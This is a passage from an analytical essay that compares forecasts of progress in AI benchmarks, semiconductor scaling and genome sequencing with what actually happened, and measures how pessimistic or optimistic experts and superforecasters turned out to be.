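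Four of those concerned AI's performance on tests. The institute looked up the probability each group had given to what actually happened, and published the figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
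| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each of these probabilities is better treated as the chance the experts gave to progress at least as fast as what happened. Over many questions, an unbiased forecaster's figures would average about 50%, with as many above as below. It would be unfair to add the four probabilities up and say that the experts expected one of the four outcomes when all four happened, because the outcomes determined which probabilities the institute looked up. If progress had been slower, the table would contain the probabilities of lower scores.

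By that standard the experts were too pessimistic, and the superforecasters much more so. All four of the experts' figures are below 50%. That would happen by chance one time in sixteen if the questions were independent, but they were far from independent, because the same improvement in language models contributed to all four outcomes. The result is therefore moderate evidence that AI experts underestimated progress two to three years ahead.

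Some of the difference between the two groups may be due to who knew about recent results. In the first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time they were answering, and Steinhardt thought the AI experts might have done better simply because they knew about it. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts.

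Both groups made the opposite error on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

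The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them less pessimistic on AI and more optimistic on climate. If working in a field made people pessimistic about it, we would expect the opposite. However, the amount of carbon dioxide that machines capture depends on who pays to build them, while one good model from one laboratory is enough to raise a benchmark score. The climate forecasters may have been about right on what engineers could do but wrong on what governments and investors would pay for.

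Across all 38 questions, experts answering within their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everybody's answers improved accuracy a good deal. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

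The finding suggests that the forecasters' knowledge, on average, added little to what the recent data already showed. But many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur, and mechanical rules do well on those. The finding therefore doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the MATH score by extending the earlier trend, which was nearly flat before Minerva.

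It is too early to know how the tournament participants' errors change at longer horizons, because the next large group of questions resolves in 2030. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060. They gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and the experts gave 9%. Participants' accuracy on the short-range questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk, so it helps little in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust.

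### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The same institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. It surveys the panel about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years. In the first three rounds, 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accuracy.

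More than half of these experts are economists or policy specialists, so LEAP's median expert is not quite a researcher forecasting progress in their own field. This matters little, because *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the four groups gave similar forecasts, with differences that were rarely statistically significant. Employees of the top AI laboratories were less likely than others to accept the invitation, and people connected with effective altruism, a movement that focuses heavily on the risks of AI, were more likely to. Reweighting the answers to correct for this barely changed them.

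Several of LEAP's questions ask about a near date and a distant one. One of them uses a measure of progress from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and works out how long a task the model can complete with a given rate of success. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours succeeds on about four in five of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. (METR's "horizon" is a length of task, and has nothing to do with the distance of a forecast.)

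| Question | When LEAP asked | Median expert's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Summer 2025 | 75% by 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro | Late 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Spring 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, 8 hours in 2030 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
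| Chance that AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially helps | Summer 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 |

FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. Only 23% of the experts expected AI to reach 90% on it by 2030. Todd, a panel member who was more optimistic than most, forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, which AI passed a year early.

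The coding forecasts went out of date fastest. LEAP collected them between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. However, a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard section then had only 15 problems, and that the leading models had each solved one at the time of the survey. GPT-5.2 solved five. The expert forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems, so one lucky solution would have noticeably changed the score.

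The METR forecasts did little better. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the 80% time horizon was an hour and a half. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) recounts that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase that experts expected by the end of the year had happened in under three weeks. Todd had forecast about six hours for the end of 2026, and in October he thought that was on track.

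METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, gives time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. That figure is for a 50% success rate on a new and harder set of tasks, so it doesn't resolve LEAP's question, but it makes a stall in progress after May very unlikely.

The panel's large errors all concern what AI can do, and its forecasts of AI adoption were more accurate. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd judges that they were right. The panel slightly underestimated the share of work done with AI's help, forecasting 4% for the end of 2025 when the actual figure was 5.7%.

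### Errors for 2026 and for 2030

LEAP seems at first to support the idea that pessimism grows with the horizon. If an expert answered the LiveCodeBench question at the beginning of December 2025, and AI reached both 14% and 33% by the end of that month, the wait ratio is about 0.08 for the 2026 forecast and under 0.02 for the 2030 forecast.

But the ratio had to be smaller for the longer forecast. One model passed both levels at almost the same time, so the actual wait was almost the same for both forecasts, and dividing it by a longer forecast wait gives a smaller number. The MATH forecasts of 2021 have the same problem, because Minerva passed the levels forecast for 2022, 2023 and 2024 on a single day. Whenever a single jump in progress passes several forecast levels, the one forecast for the latest date looks the most pessimistic.

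Censoring also affects 2030 forecasts scored in 2026. The best score so far on a benchmark can only rise, so a forecast for 2030 can already have proved too low, but it can't prove too high until 2030. LEAP's median expert also expected that by 2030 generative AI would assist in 18% of American working hours, driverless cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips, and AI would consume 7% of US electricity. Any of these may turn out to be too optimistic, but for now LEAP's known errors about 2030 can include only forecasts that were too low.

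Comparing the panel's answers with each other avoids both problems. The median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours in December, doubling about every seven months. The median expert then expected it to reach 8 hours in 2030, which is only one and a quarter more doublings, or roughly one every three years. The LiveCodeBench answers show a similar slowdown. Experts expected the score to double within about a year, from one problem in 15 to two in 15, and then to take more than three years to double again.

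On both questions, the experts expected fast progress to slow sharply after the first year. METR's November report found that time horizons at the 50% success rate were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% time horizon has doubled at the same rate, the doubling time the experts forecast for 2026 was about twice as long as the current one, and the doubling time implied for later years was about nine times as long as the current one.

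Experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on money and computing power, and it may still come. The calculation also combines the median answers to two differently worded questions, so it may not describe what any one expert believed. Superforecasters who looked at the same data expected the eight-hour mark in 2028, which implies a much milder slowdown.

The forecasts for the Millennium problems don't imply that progress will slow. The median probabilities imply that AI had about a 4% chance of succeeding in each year up to 2030 and about a 7% chance in each year after that, so the experts were cautious about the near years and slightly less cautious about the distant ones.

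### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Some groups came closer than LEAP's experts, and a few were too optimistic. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the 421 respondents as mostly junior, with 73% reporting some professional or academic experience in AI. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, much earlier than the pooled date of 2047 from researchers in the 2023 ESPAI survey. The starting scores below include those of OpenAI's o3 model, which the company announced while the survey was open.

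| Measure | Start of 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

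The respondents did not lean strongly towards optimism or pessimism on benchmarks. They were almost exactly right on two, too optimistic on one and too pessimistic on two. Their FrontierMath forecast was higher than what LEAP's panel, answering more than six months later, mostly expected for the end of 2026.

Respondents were inclined to expect a great deal from AI, but they forecast only about half the true revenue. One cause was that the survey used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 as its starting figure. Epoch AI calculates that the correct figure for the end of that year was $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19 billion, because revenue grew nearly fivefold within twelve months.

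Accurate forecasts of one year's benchmark scores do not show that a forecaster is also right about when HLMI will arrive. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the benchmark results would "naively indicate" that AI is on course for HLMI in 2030, but respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it sooner.

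The AI Futures Project had itself published a much bolder forecast, the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems automate software work and then AI research, and reach superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that the scenario's measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who were scoring their own scenario, raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. At those rates, a development that the scenario placed a year ahead takes sixteen to eighteen months, a wait ratio of 1.3 to 1.5.

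The errors varied considerably between measures. *AI 2027* put the top score on SWE-bench Verified at 85% by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. By September 2026, the scenario gave the largest AI company $38 billion in revenue, well below the roughly $65 billion that Todd estimates Anthropic was earning. The scenario was too fast on most measures, but this doesn't show that the authors' median forecasts were too optimistic. They intended the scenario as the single most likely course of events, which they expected to be faster than their medians.

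The leaders of AI companies have made the boldest forecasts. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as expecting AI "better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's current presidency. Those dates have not yet passed. In late 2024, Elon Musk predicted AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, a date that has now passed.

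By September 2026, the website AI Forecast Ledger, in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), had marked five well-known predictions as settled. Only the Olympiad gold medal had come true on time. The four misses included Musk's prediction, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so it has the same weakness as the famous forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s. Company leaders also have investors to impress, so their optimism is poor evidence of what their researchers expect.

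### One to three years ahead

In October 2026, Todd compared all these groups' forecasts about the previous eighteen months. He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts had done better but still expected it to be too slow, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb was that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen. That is a wait ratio of 1 to 3, and a ratio of 3 is a large proportional error even though the delay is only a year.

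The evidence supports the general direction better than the order of the groups. LEAP's experts and superforecasters have mostly agreed, and by the spring of 2026 the superforecasters expected faster progress on METR's tasks than the experts did. Todd also chose which forecasts to compare, and nearly all of them concerned the same surge in one technology.

Todd's account of his own mistakes suggests how a period like this can make reasonable people look biased. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often hedged by forecasting something halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was sensible, but the faster trend continued, so every forecast made that way was too low. If progress had fallen back to its earlier rate, the same method would have produced forecasts that were too optimistic.

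Bad luck over eighteen months can't explain the earlier errors, though. Hypermind's forecasts for MATH and MMLU were far too low in 2022, and the XPT's experts made their forecasts that same year. There are perhaps only three separate surprises here, but in all three, forecasters were too pessimistic about language models.

Two results count against the view that researchers judge the next few years well. In 2022, AI experts gave an average probability of about 25% to results that AI went on to achieve within three years, and at the end of 2025, LEAP's median forecast for the following year was out of date within weeks. The evidence for the view includes Steinhardt's good forecasts for 2023, the AI Digest benchmarks, and the 2016 ESPAI survey, whose forecasts for the nearest milestones were about right in total. In that total, however, optimism about robots and video games offset pessimism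 about text and code. The benchmarks in this section mostly test language models. Performance on the one that tested resistance to altered images improved more slowly than forecast in the first year.

AI experts have often been too pessimistic about language models even one to three years ahead. The same pessimism probably accounts for some of the error in their longer-range forecasts. They may also become more pessimistic the further ahead they forecast. The best evidence of this so far is that LEAP's experts expect a sharp slowdown after 2026, though this will be an error only if the slowdown doesn't happen.

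## Forecasts by semiconductor engineers

Most AI forecasts are too recent to show how fifteen-year predictions turn out. Semiconductor engineers have published numerical forecasts since the 1960s, many of them for ten or fifteen years ahead. The target dates for nearly all of those have passed, so missing outcomes are much less of a problem here. But the forecasters were all insiders, so their record can't show whether outsiders would have done better.

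### Moore's two forecasts

In 1965 Gordon Moore headed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian maker of integrated circuits, or chips, which are pieces of silicon carrying many transistors and other components. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of packaging over more of them but makes a fatal defect more likely, so at any time some number of components minimizes the cost of each one. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore put this number at 50 and observed that it had roughly doubled every year. According to the Computer History Museum's *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*, he had drawn a line through five data points. He extended it for ten years, to about 1,000 components in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975.

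This forecast was too optimistic. One memory chip did reach 65,000 components in 1975, but it used a technology well outside the mainstream, according to an article from the Electrochemical Society. The largest memory chip in general use had fewer than half as many transistors and did not enter production until 1976. The article gives the real pace between 1965 and 1975 as a doubling every 17 months. At that pace, ten doublings take 14 years instead of ten, a wait ratio of 1.4.

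Moore (1975), by then a co-founder of Intel, examined in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* why the number of components on a chip had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. He calculated that larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of 100 came from cleverer design, which left less of the surface idle, and Moore thought there was room for only another factor of four. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by 1980, with several million components on a chip by 1985.

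Moore's second forecast was very good. Memory chips with about two million components came onto the market roughly when he had predicted. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and in 2016, according to *Looking to the Future* (2016), a single Nvidia chip had 15 billion. The count thus doubled 22.6 times in 45 years, or once every two years, although the later chip was about fifty times larger. Mollick (2006) remarks that glowing descriptions of Moore's law seem out of place given its actual performance, since Moore had to revise the rate after ten years. But the revision was also a forecast, and it held for four decades.

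### Physical limits

Other engineers tried to work out from physics how small devices could get. In *Maximum packing density and minimum size of semiconductor devices* (1961), Wallmark and Marcus concluded that for the devices themselves "the end of the road to smaller size has already been reached". The following year, in *Minimum Size and Maximum Packing Density of Nonredundant Semiconductor Devices* (1962), they put the smallest practical device at a cube about 10 micrometres (a hundredth of a millimetre) on a side. They assumed a computer with 100,000 components that would run for a month between failures. They argued that in smaller devices, the number of impurity atoms, which give silicon its useful electrical properties, would vary too much from one device to the next. They also argued that heat and cosmic rays would cause failures, and that manufacturers could not make such small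 parts accurately.

Chips had lines 5 micrometres wide by 1975, and whole memory cells were less than 10 micrometres across by the early 1980s. Manufacturing accuracy turned out to have been limited by the methods of 1962, not by physics. Cosmic rays do cause errors in modern chips, but engineers now add spare bits that detect and correct many of these errors. Wallmark and Marcus had assumed a machine with no such redundancy, though they suggested it as a way round the limit.

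A decade later, Hoeneisen and Mead (1972), in *Fundamental limitations in microelectronics*, studied the MOS transistor, which came to dominate the industry. A voltage on an electrode called the gate controls the current through a channel beneath it, and a thin layer of oxide insulates the gate from the channel. If the transistor is too small, the oxide breaks down or current flows through the channel even when the transistor is off. Hoeneisen and Mead reached the then encouraging conclusion that the channel could be ten times shorter than in the smallest transistors of the day, or about a quarter of a micrometre. The industry passed this limit in the late 1990s by using lower voltages, thinner oxide and more carefully placed impurities.

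In 1995 the American engineer James Meindl put the minimum channel length for a standard design at about 100 nanometres. The National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* lists his assumptions, including an oxide 3 nanometres thick, because electrons tunnel through anything much thinner. By 2001 gates were about 65 nanometres long. Manufacturers had used thinner oxide and accepted the resulting leakage. In 2007 Intel began to replace the oxide with a material that could be thicker and still work.

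*Physical Limits of Silicon CMOS* describes more than two decades of papers announcing barriers at 1 micrometre, then 100 nanometres, then 10. All of them were wrong. Their calculations were mostly sound, but each depended on some part of the technology staying the same, such as the thickness of a layer or the need for every component to work, and the industry then changed that part. The papers were therefore too pessimistic as forecasts, though some were meant only to describe the limits of a particular design.

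### The repeated end of optical lithography

Chip makers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask and a lens onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical, the resist. This is optical lithography, and the smallest feature it can print is

resolution = *k* × wavelength / numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens handles, and *k* depends on the resist and the manufacturing process.

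Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, found that experts had been confidently predicting the end of optical lithography since 1977. At that time they assumed a *k* of 1, a largest practical aperture of 0.167 and a shortest usable wavelength of 0.24 micrometres, which gives a resolution limit of 1.44 micrometres. They saw little point in a larger aperture because depth of focus shrinks with the square of the aperture. Chip makers wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution so that slight unevenness in the wafer would not blur the image.

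Within about ten years, lens makers, led by Nikon and Canon, had reached apertures that experts in 1977 had thought impossible. Chip makers learned to work with a depth of focus no greater than the resolution, which allowed apertures of up to 0.5. Better resists and tighter control brought *k* down to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. Henderson interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry and concluded that they had mistaken the current performance of lenses, resists and customers for absolute limits.

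By the time she wrote, experts had revised the limit of optical lithography to 0.2 micrometres (200 nanometres) and expected a successor to replace it for the most advanced chips within three or four years. It remained in use for those chips for another 25 years, a wait ratio of about 7. Using 193-nanometre light and water between the lens and the wafer, optical lithography can print lines about 40 nanometres wide in one exposure and narrower lines in several.

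The same forecasts were much too optimistic about the successors to optical lithography. IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. Its masks were fragile and had to be the same size as the finished circuit, while optical masks could be five times larger. Engineers designed the first X-ray machines to print features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by 1994 a machine had to print 0.1-micrometre features to be worth buying. Electron beams had been able to draw finer lines than light for decades. Pease, an electrical engineer, recalls that they produced lines under 100 nanometres wide in 1960 and a 10-nanometre feature three years later. A forecast limited to what electron beams could do in a laboratory would have been right, but factories didn't adopt them for mass production, where optical machines were much faster.

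### The roadmaps

In 1992 about 200 people from American companies, universities and government agencies met in Texas to agree on a timetable for the next fifteen years. The timetable became known as the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, and an international version, the ITRS, replaced it at the end of the decade. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) reproduces the 1992 targets. The dates below show when the targets were met. Those up to 2001 come from the ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003), and the last two are approximate.

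| Smallest feature (micrometres) | Target year | Forecast wait (years) | Achieved | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1995 | 3 | 1995 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 1998 | 6 | 1997 | 0.8 |
| 0.18 | 2001 | 9 | 1999 | 0.8 |
| 0.12 | 2004 | 12 | About 2002 | 0.8 |
| 0.10 | 2007 | 15 | By 2004 | 0.8 |

This looks like a mild version of the claim that researchers get the near future right and expect distant advances too late. The error grew from zero to three years, but it stopped growing as a proportion of the wait after the second target. The 1994 roadmap fits this pattern too. It forecast features of 0.07 micrometres in 2010, and memory makers reached that size in about 2007, so the actual wait was again about 0.8 times the forecast wait.

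All these ratios have the same cause. The engineers assumed that features would keep shrinking by 30% every three years, but after 1995 each 30% reduction took two years. The table is therefore closer to one observation than to five. The engineers projected an exponential trend and got its rate wrong, so they did not mistake compounding growth for a straight line.

Targets for memory capacity in the same 1992 roadmap were too optimistic. The engineers expected 64-megabit memory chips in 1995, when the largest in regular production held 16 megabits. They expected 16-gigabit chips in 2007, but these arrived in about 2016, a wait ratio of 1.6. They missed partly because they expected memory chips to grow from 132 to 1,000 square millimetres, while manufacturers found it more profitable to keep them small. Their forecasts for feature size were too pessimistic, so whether the engineers seem pessimistic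 or optimistic depends on which measure is used.

Once the engineers noticed the faster pace, they kept expecting it to end. In 1999 they scheduled the 130-nanometre generation for 2002, three years after the previous one, and then had to bring it forward to 2001. In the 2001 edition they again forecast a return to the three-year cycle. Kahng, who had chaired one of the edition's working groups, presented this forecast in *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002) with the comment "but….so we have said before". This time the forecast was right, at least for memory, where the next two steps took about three years each. The AI experts on the LEAP panel similarly expect fast progress to slow sharply after 2026. The chip engineers' experience suggests that such forecasts can be wrong several times before they are right.

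### Clock speeds

*2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues, 2002) summarises the 2001 roadmap, which set targets for half-pitch and clock speed. Half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines in a memory chip. Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor completes per second, and 1 gigahertz (GHz) is a billion cycles per second. The table compares these targets with the half-pitch that memory makers reported and the speed of the fastest ordinary PC processors.

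| Year (horizon) | Half-pitch target | Half-pitch achieved | Clock target | Clock achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 (3 years) | 90 nm | 90 nm | 4.0 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| 2006 (5 years) | 70 nm | 80 nm | 5.6 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| 2010 (9 years) | 45 nm | About 40 nm | 11.5 GHz | Under 4 GHz |
| 2016 (15 years) | 22 nm | About 18 nm | 28.8 GHz | 4 to 5 GHz |

In the same year, the same engineers forecast one quantity closely for fifteen years but overestimated clock speed by a factor of about six. Their clock speed forecasts got worse at longer horizons because they were too optimistic, not too pessimistic.

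Earlier forecasts did not predict that clock speeds would stop rising. Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001) lists the targets from the roadmap's 1999 edition as 2.1 GHz for 2001, 3.5 GHz for 2004 and 4.15 GHz for 2005. Intel sold a 3.8 GHz processor in late 2004, so the targets held for five years and were even slightly low. But by December 2006, in *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World*, the AMD engineer Naffziger (2006) was showing a chart of clock speeds that had levelled off below 4 GHz.

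The cause was power. As long as engineers could lower the voltage as transistors shrank, smaller transistors could switch faster without making the chip hotter. But a transistor that works at a very low voltage also leaks current when it is off. In the 1974 paper that introduced this approach to shrinking, the engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues had pointed out that the leakage would not scale down with the transistors. The 2001 targets required the supply voltage of fast chips to fall from 1.1 volts to 0.4 by 2016, but it never got that low.

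The engineers also knew in 2001 that the targets conflicted. Allan and colleagues calculated that processors built with existing design techniques would exceed their power limits more than 25-fold by 2016. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a review of the old roadmaps, finds that the editions up to 2005 nevertheless kept the high clock targets. In 2007 the engineers cut the targets to 4.7 GHz for that year, rising about 8% a year. This was still too optimistic, since it implies about 9.4 GHz in 2016. By 2011 they seem to have lowered the growth rate to about 4%.

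In July 2005, even though clock speeds had already stalled, Bob Doering of Texas Instruments called the proposed new roadmap "significantly more aggressive" on several measures of shrinking, according to *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005). Gate length was one measure that fell behind schedule. The 2001 target for 2016 was 9 nanometres, but later editions of the roadmap pushed the gate targets back by three years and then by another five.

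### The trend and the techniques

Engineers may have been pessimistic about the overall trend but optimistic about particular techniques. They were optimistic about the successors to optical lithography, including the one that finally succeeded, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. According to Kahng's overview, engineers in 2001 expected optical lithography to last until the 65-nanometre generation, due in 2007. They expected the next generation, due in 2010, to need something new, most probably EUV. EUV entered mass production in 2019, so the wait was eighteen years, twice the nine forecast. Many in the industry had hoped to have it even sooner, by the middle of the 2000s. The hardest part was the light source, which fires a laser at droplets of molten tin and for years was far too dim for a factory.

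Larger wafers are a similar case. The 1992 roadmap allowed for 400-millimetre wafers from 1998, but the industry moved to 300 millimetres. The industry next planned to have 450-millimetre wafers in production by 2014 to 2016 (Allan, 2010), but manufacturers later abandoned the plan. Nobody doubted that such wafers were feasible, but equipment makers would have had to redesign almost every machine in a factory, and too few customers were willing to pay for it.

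But engineers underestimated optical lithography, the technique they already used, for decades. Their forecasts of the overall trend were not consistently pessimistic. Moore's first forecast was too optimistic, and his second was about right. *VLSI Device Trends and Limitations* (1988) extended the historical shrinkage of 13% a year and predicted 0.1 micrometres around 2000, which was a few years too early. People who reasoned from limits were the most pessimistic, and those who extended the trend did better, except on clock speed.

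Simple probability may explain much of this. A new technique works only if all its parts do. If a light source, a mask and a resist each have a 70% chance of being ready on time, and the chances are independent, all three will be ready only 34% of the time. But the trend could continue if any one of several routes worked. With three independent routes, each with a 40% chance, at least one will succeed 78% of the time. An engineer who looks at the routes one by one and doubts each of them may conclude that the trend will probably end, even though it is more likely to continue. This reasoning does not apply to clock speed, because almost every way of raising it ran into the same limit on power.

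### Forecasts that were also targets

The roadmaps differ from most forecasts because firms worked to make them come true. Allan and colleagues explain that the engineers wrote them as a challenge, asking what the industry would need to develop to keep following Moore's law. The ITRS (2001) says the earlier editions gave "clear targets for researchers". Spencer and Seidel report that in 1994 many experts doubted the pace could last but couldn't agree on how it would slow, so the organisers based the roadmap on the old pace.

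Companies planned around the roadmap, which could have made its forecasts more accurate or made them look too pessimistic. If makers of lenses, resists and masks all prepare for the same year, the technology is more likely to arrive that year. But a chip maker that knows when its rivals expect to be ready has a reason to be ready a year earlier, and if every chip maker does this, the roadmap looks pessimistic. Some of the early arrivals in the 1990s may have happened this way.

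A forecast date can depend heavily on its purpose. In 1991 a government advisory committee asked engineers whether the United States could develop a 0.12-micrometre process by 2000, about one generation ahead of what people then expected. The engineers thought it was technically possible but questioned whether it was worth the money. A year later the roadmap projected the same feature size for 2004. It arrived in about 2002, midway between the two dates.

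The clock speeds in the roadmaps were targets, so they may not show what engineers believed either. The roadmaps marked some targets as having no known solution, and Kahng listed "Requirement" versus "Prediction" among the tensions in writing them. The review's author asked people in the industry whether the high clock targets had been failed predictions or deliberately ambitious. Only Dennard answered the question. He said he couldn't comment on wishful thinking versus hard facts, but that "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game."

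### A field chosen for its success

People often discuss forecasts about chips because the trend lasted for half a century, which makes the field a biased sample. Suppose engineers in twenty fields each predict that their trend will end within ten years, and those in eighteen fields are right. The other two fields become famous, and their engineers look far too pessimistic, although most of the engineers' predictions were correct. The falling cost of DNA sequencing is a popular example for the same reason.

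Clock speed offers a partial check on this bias because its growth stopped, though in the late 1990s that growth seemed about as dependable as the growth in transistor numbers. If chips were known only for their clock speed, they would be a standard example of experts being too optimistic.

### Transistor scaling in 2026

Transistors are still shrinking, but slowly. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production of what it calls a 2-nanometre process at the end of 2025. Such names used to refer to half-pitch, but Iwai (2009) had already warned that the name "45 nm" did not match any corresponding dimension of the chip. The gates on the newest chips are more than 10 nanometres long, so the industry still has not met the target set in 2001 for 2016. TSMC advertised about 15% more transistors in the same area than in its previous process. A new generation once fitted roughly twice as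 many.

Transistor numbers have held up better, because manufacturers now join several pieces of silicon into one product. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion transistors on two pieces. Since the company's 2016 chip, the number of transistors had doubled about every two years for the whole product, but nearly every three years for a single piece of silicon. In Intel's *Press Kit* on Moore's law, Ann Kelleher, then head of the company's technology development, says she is confident the law will continue "for the next decade or longer". She appears to be counting advances in packaging as well as smaller transistors.

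## Forecasts by geneticists

The cost of reading DNA has fallen exponentially, a trend as famous as the one for transistors. Geneticists have also forecast when medical advances would arrive and bet on biological facts, so their record can show whether the same researchers make different errors on different subjects.

A genome is an organism's complete DNA. The human genome is a string of about 3 billion chemical units called bases, which come in four types, and sequencing means finding their order. In the 1980s, researchers usually sequenced a DNA fragment by making partial copies that ended at each possible base, sorting the copies by length, and reading off the order. They could read at most 500 bases at a time.

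### Sequencing the human genome

In June 1986, some of the best-known molecular biologists met at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York and argued about whether to sequence the whole human genome. In *The Human Genome Project*, a history of how the US government came to fund the work, Cook-Deegan recounts the estimates that Walter Gilbert, co-inventor of one sequencing method, gave there. At the 1986 rate of 2 million bases a year, a reference sequence would take a thousand years. Gilbert thought ordinary progress would cut that to 100 years. He estimated that a dedicated effort would be far quicker but require 30,000 person-years and cost about $3 billion, at $1 a base.

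Other estimates varied widely. The Nobel laureate David Baltimore also estimated that the task would take 100 years, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Notes from a Revolution*. Charles DeLisi, who started the first government programme at the Department of Energy, thought the work could either be spread over 30 years or compressed into 10.

Collins, McKusick and Jegalian recall in *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science* that many scientists thought the project technologically impractical. But the best-known opponents mostly questioned its value or feared it would harm other research. Robert Weinberg, a cancer researcher, argued that most of the sequence would reveal very little because so little of the genome codes for proteins. The microbiologist Bernard Davis thought individual laboratories would do the work anyway. David Botstein, a geneticist, objected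 to the way of working, saying that if Lewis and Clark had mapped the American West a millimetre at a time, they would still be in North Dakota. Someone who thinks a project wasteful may still forecast its completion date accurately.

Two official panels made more careful estimates. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Report on the Human Genome Initiative* (1987) calculated that sequencing both strands of the DNA would cost $6 billion at commercial prices, $1 billion with machines then under development in Japan, and $60 million with future automation. It gave no date for the cheapest option, so nobody can judge the accuracy of that forecast. It did set goals for the end of 1995, with projected spending of $1 billion by then.

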